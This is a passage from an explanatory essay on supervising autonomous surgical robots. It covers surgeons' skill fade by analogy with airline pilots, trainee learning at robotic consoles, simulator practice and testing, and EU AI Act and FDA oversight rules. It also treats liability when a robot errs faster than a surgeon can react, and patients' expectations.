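| | Faulty airspeed readings: avoiding a stall warning | 15 of 16 |

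The pilots' hand-flying held up well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids off. Their navigation held up poorly, and only one finished the flight without a serious navigation error. Nearly all could still operate the radio equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. When the altimeter failed, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but the five who did not compare it with the other altimeters in the cockpit all strayed from their altitude.

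The results from abandoned landings complicate this pattern. The pilots missed 12 of 32 speed targets when hand-flying with some of the aids on, but only 2 of 32 with those aids off. Partial automation can evidently be harder to use than none, and this may also apply to robots that share a task with the surgeon.

The experiment had no earlier scores for these pilots, so it can't prove that they had lost the thinking skills. In an older study that did have earlier scores, Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

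Casner and colleagues think the skills depend on what pilots do while the automation is working. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the navigation computer was on and 5 per cent when it was off. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, or roughly 30 per cent of the variation). Perhaps they had lost the skill because they stopped following the computer's work, but easily distracted people might navigate worse even if they had never used a computer.

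### What the split would mean for a supervising surgeon

If surgeons resemble these pilots, one who takes over from a robot might sew and clip competently but misjudge which tube they are clipping, or see the blood pressure fall and be slow to work out why. The heart surgeons' apparent failure to notice complications fits this pattern better than the decline in dexterity that Yang and colleagues suggested in 2017.

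I would not rely too heavily on this, because surgery demands finer hand control than flying an airliner and feels different from patient to patient.

The pilots had also mastered hand-flying before they came to rely on automation, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for people with less initial training. A surgeon who has done open operations for twenty years has a similar grounding in manual skills, but a trainee who starts with robots may not.

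The form of oversight could affect judgement more than dexterity. A surgeon who draws each cutting line for a robot still practises using their knowledge of anatomy, even without making the cuts. If the robot chooses its own cuts, the surgeon gets that practice only by following along mentally, for example by deciding where the next cut should go before the robot makes it. Casner and colleagues recommend this kind of active monitoring for pilots, but they doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

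### Trainees at the robotic console

Trainee surgeons traditionally watch an operation, then do the easier parts, then take on harder parts under supervision. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found that this apprenticeship worked well in open surgery but badly in robotic surgery.

Beane compared the two at five hospitals over two years, then interviewed people at 13 leading US teaching hospitals, including senior surgeons and trainees whom those surgeons considered high-performing or average. He observed 94 operations lasting 478 hours in total, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

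In open surgery, the senior surgeon needs a second pair of hands, so the trainee takes part by default. At a robotic console, one person controls all the instruments. *Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) gives the example of a trainee who leads much of an open prostate operation, but six months later would be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes of a four-hour robotic one. UC Santa Barbara quotes Beane as saying that trainees get ten to twenty times less practice. Neither figure is a reliable average for trainees today, because the 15 minutes is an illustration and the ten-to-twenty-fold difference is one researcher's estimate.

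The practice trainees got was also worse. The Conversation's *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* describes senior surgeons who criticized trainees in front of the team and repeatedly took back control. A trainee who makes a mistake in open surgery usually keeps working in some role, but one who makes a mistake at the console can only watch.

In Robohub's *Beyond safety*, Beane explains that he collected data only on the da Vinci and mainly on urology. He chose urology because urologists had the most experience with the robot, so the hospitals' inexperience with it could not fully explain the problem. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) describes the same cause, noting that the robot makes the surgeon less dependent on assistance.

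The da Vinci is teleoperated, so none of this involved autonomy. The trainees got less practice because a senior surgeon did more of the operation than before. Trainees' skills can therefore suffer even when the machine's level of autonomy stays at zero.

Autonomous robots could make the problem worse by taking over the easy tasks that trainees start with. In Beane's example of open surgery, the senior trainee lets a junior one place the last line of stitches. Suturing is one of the first tasks engineers have tried to automate.

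### How some trainees still learned

A few trainees became skilled anyway. Beane calls their approach shadow learning because it broke the usual norms and mostly happened out of sight. Some specialized in robotics early and neglected other training. Some practiced on simulators and watched videos of operations in their spare time. Others found ways to operate with little supervision, near the limit of their ability.

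One way to do that was to rotate into a department where the senior surgeons were less skilled with the robot. Those surgeons knew the trainees came from an expert programme, so they let them do more. They were also less able to spot poor work. This may have given the trainees good practice, but it put patients at risk.

These methods don't necessarily explain why the trainees succeeded. Beane did not assign anyone to a method, and the most able or determined trainees may also have been the most likely to seek extra practice. More worryingly, most trainees struggled but still qualified to perform robotic surgery when their training ended.

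Trainees also had to learn both open and robotic surgery in too little time, and Beane found that they often mastered neither. This is a problem for patients when a robot fails and the surgeon has to finish through an open incision.

### Learning with an assistant and working without it

Two experiments from 2025 had more encouraging results for novices. In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistants on the Acquisition of Laparoscopic Surgical Spatial Navigation Skills*, Nelson, Kas and colleagues (2025) studied how people learn to steer a surgical camera. The camera looks out at an angle from the end of a long tube, so turning the tube changes which way is "up" on the screen and makes the controls confusing.

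The 24 participants, aged 18 to 25 and new to the task, used a mouse and keyboard to point a virtual camera at a target. Eight had no help, eight had a passive assistant that showed the whole workspace from outside, and eight had an active assistant that showed them which way to move. Both assistants were simulations rather than working AI, and the researchers built errors into them. After four weekly training sessions, everyone did a fifth session without help.

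The groups trained with a passive assistant, an active assistant and no assistant all improved during training, and Nelson and colleagues found no significant reliance on the assistants. But the group with the active assistant did worst in the final session on all four measures. One measure compares the tool's path with the ideal path, with 1 being ideal. The averages were 1.78 with the passive assistant, 1.95 with no assistant and 2.59 with the active one.

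With eight people per group, the lack of a significant difference proves little. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between the active and unassisted groups runs from 0.2 in the active group's favour to 1.5 against it. Those who trained with the active assistant could have learned slightly more than the unassisted group or much less. The pilot study can't rule out dependence, and Nelson and colleagues plan a larger study.

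The passive group did significantly better than the active group on another measure of path length. The passive assistant gave people information but let them choose the movement, while the active one chose it for them. In the experiments that Onnasch and colleagues combined, automation that chose the action also seemed to leave people less prepared for its failure. If the larger study confirms the difference, trainees might do better with software that shows them the anatomy than with software that shows them where to cut.

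In the second experiment, *Evaluation of (Shared) Autonomy in Robot-Assisted Vitreoretinal Surgery Using a Surgical Model* (2025), surgeons and novices positioned a needle in a realistic model of an eye. They worked by hand, with an ordinary two-handed robot control, and with a new one-handed control. The new control made experts more accurate. It also helped novices reach consistent accuracy sooner, and their workload fell faster. A fully automated version was as accurate as the surgeons.

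These results show how novices performed with the robot but, unlike the camera experiment, not what they could do once the assistance was removed. A novice who quickly becomes accurate with a robotic control may have learned to position a needle or only to use that control, and finding out which would require testing the novice without the robot.

### Practising on simulators

Simulator practice puts no patient at risk and suits the skills that seem to fade fastest. Casner and colleagues cite good evidence that computer-based simulators could help pilots maintain their thinking skills. They also cite Boet and colleagues (2011), who found that people retained their skill in a complex medical procedure for at least a year after a single realistic simulation session.

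Simulators also give trainees uninterrupted time at the controls. In CU Anschutz's *Residents build robotic surgery skills*, trainees who had mostly assisted at the bedside describe a practice class as some of their most uninterrupted console time so far. Their accounts support the class's value as practice but don't show that they operated better afterwards. Beane wants trainees to struggle and recover from mistakes in real operations as well as simulated ones.

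What surgeons practise matters too. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training covers only a few familiar failures. A surgeon who rehearses the same simulated bleed every year could have the same problem, so training should include faults the surgeon does not expect.

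*Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists a decline in specialist skills as a possible drawback of sharing information more widely within the team. Its solution is automated information sharing, which might help a team spot a problem but would not give a surgeon practice at fixing it.

### Reserving some operations for manual surgery

A hospital could instead require surgeons to do some operations by hand. Real operations exercise all of a surgeon's skills at once, along with the team's, and the Pennsylvania results suggest that regular operating of almost any kind helps. But if the robot gives better results, patients who have manual surgery can expect worse ones so that the surgeon can practice.

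The cost in extra complications is

operations reserved × (complication rate by hand − complication rate with the robot).

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients a year and reserves 10 for manual surgery. Suppose also that complications occur in 5 per cent of manual operations and 3 per cent of robotic ones. Operating on those 10 by hand causes 0.2 extra complications a year, or one every five years. To offset this, the manual practice has to prevent as many complications among the other 90 patients, mainly when the robot fails and the surgeon has to finish by hand.

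| Robotic operations that the surgeon must finish by hand | Rescues a year | Reduction in complications needed per rescue |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 4 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.9 | 22 percentage points |

The figures are hypothetical, but they show that the policy becomes harder to justify as robots become more reliable. When rescues are rare, the policy is worthwhile only if each rescue is very dangerous when the surgeon is out of practice, or if manual practice also makes the surgeon better at noticing the robot's mistakes. Nobody has measured either benefit.

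If manual surgery is as good as robotic surgery, reserving some operations for surgeons to perform manually does not make patients' outcomes worse. In the 2003 ROBODOC trial, patients did better with manual surgery. For newer autonomous robots, the difference is unknown. Battaglia, Boehm and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Autonomous Surgery*, searched the literature and found no studies of how full or partial autonomy affects patients' outcomes.

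Practice is easier to justify for trainees, because a skill acquired early can benefit patients for decades. Green, Mahuron and colleagues (2019), in *Integrating Robotic Technology Into Resident Training*, interviewed 24 robotic surgeons and recommended giving trainees more access to basic robotic cases. That would help them learn the console, but they would still need separate practice in open surgery.

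### Testing surgeons periodically

Aviation rules account for how quickly different skills fade. Casner and colleagues note that pilots who haven't flown for almost two years are still allowed to fly by sight with no passengers, but after six months they are not allowed to fly on instruments alone, which demands more thinking. Hospitals could set similar limits for surgeons who mostly supervise.

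Patients' outcomes alone would reveal a decline too slowly. The average surgeon in the Pennsylvania data did about 67 bypasses a year, and about two of those patients died in hospital. If the surgeon's mortality rate rose by a tenth, one more patient would die every five or six years, which nobody could distinguish from chance. On a simulator, an examiner could introduce a dozen faults in an afternoon and score the surgeon's response to each.

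A useful test would measure surgeons' manual dexterity and also make them identify the anatomy without labels and diagnose a fault that triggers no alarm. A test of dexterity alone would be the easiest to run, but the 747 pilots would probably have passed one. The hospital would also need to offer retraining to surgeons whose skills had declined. Until they passed the test again, those surgeons could supervise a robot only if a colleague with current manual skills was close enough to take over.

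## What the law requires of the overseeing surgeon

A hospital that tested its supervising surgeons in this way would do more than European law explicitly requires. The human oversight rule in the EU's 2024 AI Act will cover many autonomous surgical robots from August 2028. It mainly concerns whether a person can understand and stop the machine, and doesn't mention whether that person could finish the operation by hand.

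### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider, normally the robot's manufacturer, must build oversight measures into the robot, identify measures for the deployer (normally the hospital) to carry out, or do both.

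The provider must also enable overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples apply the list to the hypothetical gallbladder robot.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The surgeon knows that the software is less reliable when the duct is inflamed, and can see which label it is using |
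| Remain aware of automation bias | The surgeon knows that people tend to accept the software's label |
| Interpret the output correctly | The surgeon knows what "80 per cent confident" means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The surgeon rejects the label, or does the dissection by hand |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The pedal freezes the instruments without releasing a clamped artery |

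The "safe state" is a demanding condition in surgery, since freezing the instruments is not always safe.

The list clearly covers the first half of takeover performance, which is noticing a fault and stopping the machine. It is vague about the second half, which is taking over the task. Overseers must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies", but addressing an anomaly may or may not include finishing the dissection.

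The requirement on automation bias applies particularly to systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, so it fits a surgeon who approves a robot's proposals. But it is weak because overseers need only be able to remain aware of the bias, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with faulty advice despite 20 hours of training on AI.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that by focusing on providers, the Act fails to adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. If a hospital schedules so many operations that surgeons approve proposals at a glance, a manufacturer's warning can't fix the problem. The paper also predicts that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. An inspector can check whether a manual mentions automation bias, but not whether a surgeon had it in mind before approving a cut.

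### Whether the surgeon must approve each step

Article 14 permits on-the-loop supervision. It requires approval before action only for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The article has no such rule for surgery, so a robot that clips and cuts unless the surgeon stops it could comply.

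But it would comply only if the oversight were effective and the measures matched the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. If a robot can cut a bile duct faster than a surgeon can react, a stop pedal is hardly effective oversight of that cut. The manufacturer would then have a strong reason to slow the robot down, add a reliable automatic stop or make the robot wait for approval. This interpretation seems right to me, but no court can have tested it on surgical robots, because the rule does not yet apply to them.

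### The hospital's duty to choose the overseer

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters if a junior surgeon overseeing the robot wants to stop and a senior colleague wants to continue. Support could reasonably include a second observer during the irreversible steps.

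The article does not define competence for surgery. It could mean only that the overseer can monitor the robot and stop it, or also that the overseer can complete the operation or has a colleague at hand who can. The broader reading makes more sense for patients, since the surgeons in the ROBODOC conversions had to finish with ordinary instruments. But a hospital could plausibly defend the narrow one, and neither article sets a minimum number of manual operations.

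A more general duty on staff knowledge already applies, but the European Union weakened it in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended several parts of the Act. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

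### Which robots the Act covers, and from when

A surgical robot's AI can count as high-risk because of the product it belongs to. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* quotes the test from the draft guidelines. The AI must be a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. *Annex I* lists the Medical Devices Regulation, which normally requires an outside assessment of surgical robots.

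The Omnibus narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that is used only for convenience, automation or better performance and has no bearing on safety. AI whose failure would endanger health does count, so software that steers a cutting tool would qualify, while software that only files the operating video probably would not. A robot that follows a fixed path using conventional programming, as some bone-milling robots may, might not be an AI system at all, in which case Article 14 would not apply to it.

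Lawmakers moved industrial machinery out of the main high-risk regime but left medical devices in it. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the trade association MedTech Europe expressed disappointment because it had wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through medical device law alone.

Under the original timetable, all the Act's rules would have applied by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus moved the date to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk because of Annex I. The delay covers Article 14 and the hospital's duties under Article 26.

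Many robots will be exempt for longer. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers hospitals that use the model. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2030 that has never had to satisfy Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and these may include robots at some public hospitals.

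The rules could also be relaxed before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, so that some of the Act's requirements need not apply in full. It can limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The European Commission's separate *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the medical device rules and change the list in Annex I.

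### How the FDA clears robots

According to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics*, the FDA classes most of the surgical robots it has approved as moderate-risk (class II) devices. They reach the market either through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that the robot is similar to a device already on the market (the predicate), or through the De Novo route, which is for entirely new products.

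The article warns that the 510(k) route allows "predicate creep", in which manufacturers add significant features while claiming the device is equivalent to an older one. Suppose a company gets clearance for a teleoperated robot, then for a version that places one stitch on command, and then for a version that sews a whole seam. Each version resembles the last, but the surgeon has gone from making every movement to watching. If reviewers compare each robot only with its predecessor, they may never ask how well surgeons can supervise the final version.

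The article suggests that more autonomous robots may have to move to class III, the high-risk class. It also recommends that trials measure usability and human-machine interaction as well as patient outcomes, and that regulators ensure surgical teams are adequately trained. For a robot that works under supervision, the most useful measure to add to these trials would be the share of planted faults that surgeons stop in time.

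Hospitals are better placed than device regulators to check that surgeons keep their manual skill, because hospitals decide who may operate. Clearance is a decision about a device, so it is a poor way to preserve a skill that a surgeon may lose years later. Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026), in *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, call credentialing standards for surgeons and registries of adverse events "urgent legislative priorities", which suggests that they find the present rules inadequate.

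The threat of a lawsuit gives surgeons some reason to maintain their ability to operate without a robot. Keenan and colleagues describe a robotic kidney operation in which a vessel was injured and the patient bled. The claim, which included a failure to convert to another technique, was settled for about $1.5 million. A surgeon who could no longer operate without the robot would risk the same claim.

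### Two seconds to stop the robot

Suppose a robot is clearing fat near the liver while a surgeon watches with a foot on the stop pedal. The robot mistakes an artery for loose tissue, turns towards it and reaches it two seconds later, but the surgeon's stop takes effect 2.4 seconds after the turn. The patient bleeds heavily and later sues.

The real cases that Keenan and colleagues collected all involved the da Vinci, a robot the surgeon controls, so they are an imperfect guide to liability for more autonomous systems. Keenan and colleagues found that the surgeon, the hospital, the bedside assistant and the manufacturer may share liability, and that many jurisdictions have no settled precedent. In one case, a patient died from a missed bowel leak after a robotic hysterectomy, and the verdict assigned 40 per cent of the blame to the surgeon, 40 per cent to a staffing agency and 20 per cent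 to the hospital.

In another case, closer to the hypothetical one, a robot arm moved spontaneously during a gallbladder removal and tore the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use. It was settled for $700,000, so there was no verdict on who was at fault.

In the two-second case, the arguments would probably run as follows.

| Party | Case against them | Likely defence |
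|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Was not watching closely, or should have stopped the robot earlier | No competent surgeon could have reacted in time |
| Hospital | Provided too little training, or gave the surgeon other tasks during the operation | The surgeon was qualified and had no other duties |
| Manufacturer | Sold a robot that misidentified an artery and relied on a stop that came too late | The instructions told surgeons not to use the robot where the anatomy was unclear |

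A patient who alleges negligence generally has to show that the carelessness caused the injury. If the surgeon glanced away for half a second, but an attentive surgeon would also have stopped the robot too late, the glance did not cause the injury. The surgeon would then have a good defence, and the case against the manufacturer would become stronger.

The robot's own records could help to settle this. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, notes that AI systems track the robot's every movement. Combined with the video, such a record could show when the mistake became visible and when the surgeon pressed the pedal. An expert could then replay the scene on a simulator for 20 similar surgeons. If 18 of them stopped the robot in time, the surgeon would have a lot to explain, but if only three did, it would be hard to call the surgeon careless.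 (Surgeons in a test expect something to go wrong, so they would probably react faster than a surgeon in the middle of a routine operation.)

The result also depends on what happened before those two seconds. If the robot had already mislabelled two vessels that morning, the main question would be why the surgeon kept using it.

### Blame without control

A surgeon with a stop pedal appears to be in charge, so after an injury people will naturally ask why the surgeon did not press it sooner. If nobody could have pressed it in time, the surgeon was made responsible for something they could not control. Human Rights Watch has warned of a similar problem with supervised weapons.

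There are still good reasons to hold the surgeon responsible. The surgeon agreed to supervise the robot and usually recommended it to the patient. Surgeons who could never be liable would also have less reason to refuse a dangerous machine. But these arguments support blaming a surgeon for choosing the robot or failing to watch it, not for having human reaction times.

*Evolving surgical teams* proposes human-in-the-loop control partly because it would clarify liability. The AI would offer several options for the next step, each with its estimated chance of a good outcome, and the surgeon would select, modify and carry out one of them. This avoids the two-second problem because the robot waits for the surgeon, and it leaves a clear record of who decided.

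However, a clear record does not mean the decision was well informed. In the experiment with still images, surgeons accepted most of the wrong incisions. *Evolving surgical teams* also cites evidence that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, particularly when making decisions. A log showing that the surgeon approved the cut could settle who is legally responsible, even if the surgeon had no good way to check the AI's proposal.

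In *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), a surgeon from a focus group accepts that responsibility ultimately falls on the surgeon, but the article describes liability for autonomous systems as unresolved. Jacobs wants the profession to settle liability before patients are harmed.

### What patients expect

Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people between April and July 2025 for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*. All had recently had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Their median age was 53, and 23 of them knew their surgery had been robot-assisted.

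Fifty-six per cent of respondents were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. About 43 per cent were highly willing to let the robot control the instruments, but only 14 per cent were highly willing to let it control decisions that could leave them disabled.

All of them expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work. They also expected the surgeon to stay actively involved, oversee decisions and step in if necessary. Presence alone would not be enough, since a surgeon can be in the room and have no time to intervene. Remote supervision would not meet these expectations either. Jacobs describes a surgeon in London who used a teleoperated robot to remove the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away.

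Patients also worried that surgeons would rely on robots and lose their skill. A 46-year-old woman asked, if something went wrong, "does the surgeon actually know how to finish the surgery?" Wu and colleagues call the worry justified and cite the Polish colonoscopy study, but that study doesn't fully support their conclusion. Her question is still a fair one to ask a surgeon before an operation, and 74 per cent of the patients wanted to know how the surgeon would deal with a robot failure.

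In Keenan and colleagues' review, about 31 per cent of legal claims alleged a lack of informed consent, and patients' complaints seemed to involve the risks of surgery and the surgeon's experience with the robot. Surgeons who mostly supervise could reasonably tell each patient how often they still do the operation by hand.

The percentages may not hold for patients in general. Everyone interviewed came from one medical centre, the operations were hypothetical, and the interviewers began by describing several benefits of semi-autonomous robots. That introduction could have made people more willing.

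### What surgeons and engineers recommend

*Evolving surgical teams*, a paper by specialists led from King's College London, argues that hospitals can introduce autonomy safely if they do it gradually. It proposes starting with narrow tasks such as suturing or steering the camera. Surgeons would choose which steps to delegate based on their experience and the difficulty of the case, and would learn how the robot behaves and when to intervene. The aim is for surgeons to trust the robot as much as its record warrants, which requires someone to keep that record and show it to them.

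The page for *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* summarises two replies to the article, which stress different safeguards. Russell Taylor of Johns Hopkins University wants the robot and the surgical team to share an understanding of the situation, and models of the individual patient to keep the robot within protective boundaries. A boundary can take effect faster than a surgeon can move a foot, so it would help in the two-second case, but it would fail if the model had the artery in the wrong place.

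Zorawar Singh and Louis Kavoussi of Northwell Health, a US hospital group, think AI could standardize surgery and improve results, but they want safeguards so that surgeons can still develop the expert judgement needed to oversee autonomous systems. Ehsan Jazini, a spine surgeon who uses AI in his practice, told Congdon that teaching basic skills amid so much technology is a major concern for training programmes.

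Jacobs, a trauma surgeon writing in a personal capacity for the American College of Surgeons, is more cautious. He wants surgeons to develop common standards, training and certification like those that made aviation safer. He considers this urgent partly because, he claims, robot-assisted surgery has already reached Level 4. However, none of the FDA-cleared robots that Lee and colleagues counted had reached that level. If most robots in hospitals are still at Level 1, surgeons have time to set standards for supervision before many of them have to do it.
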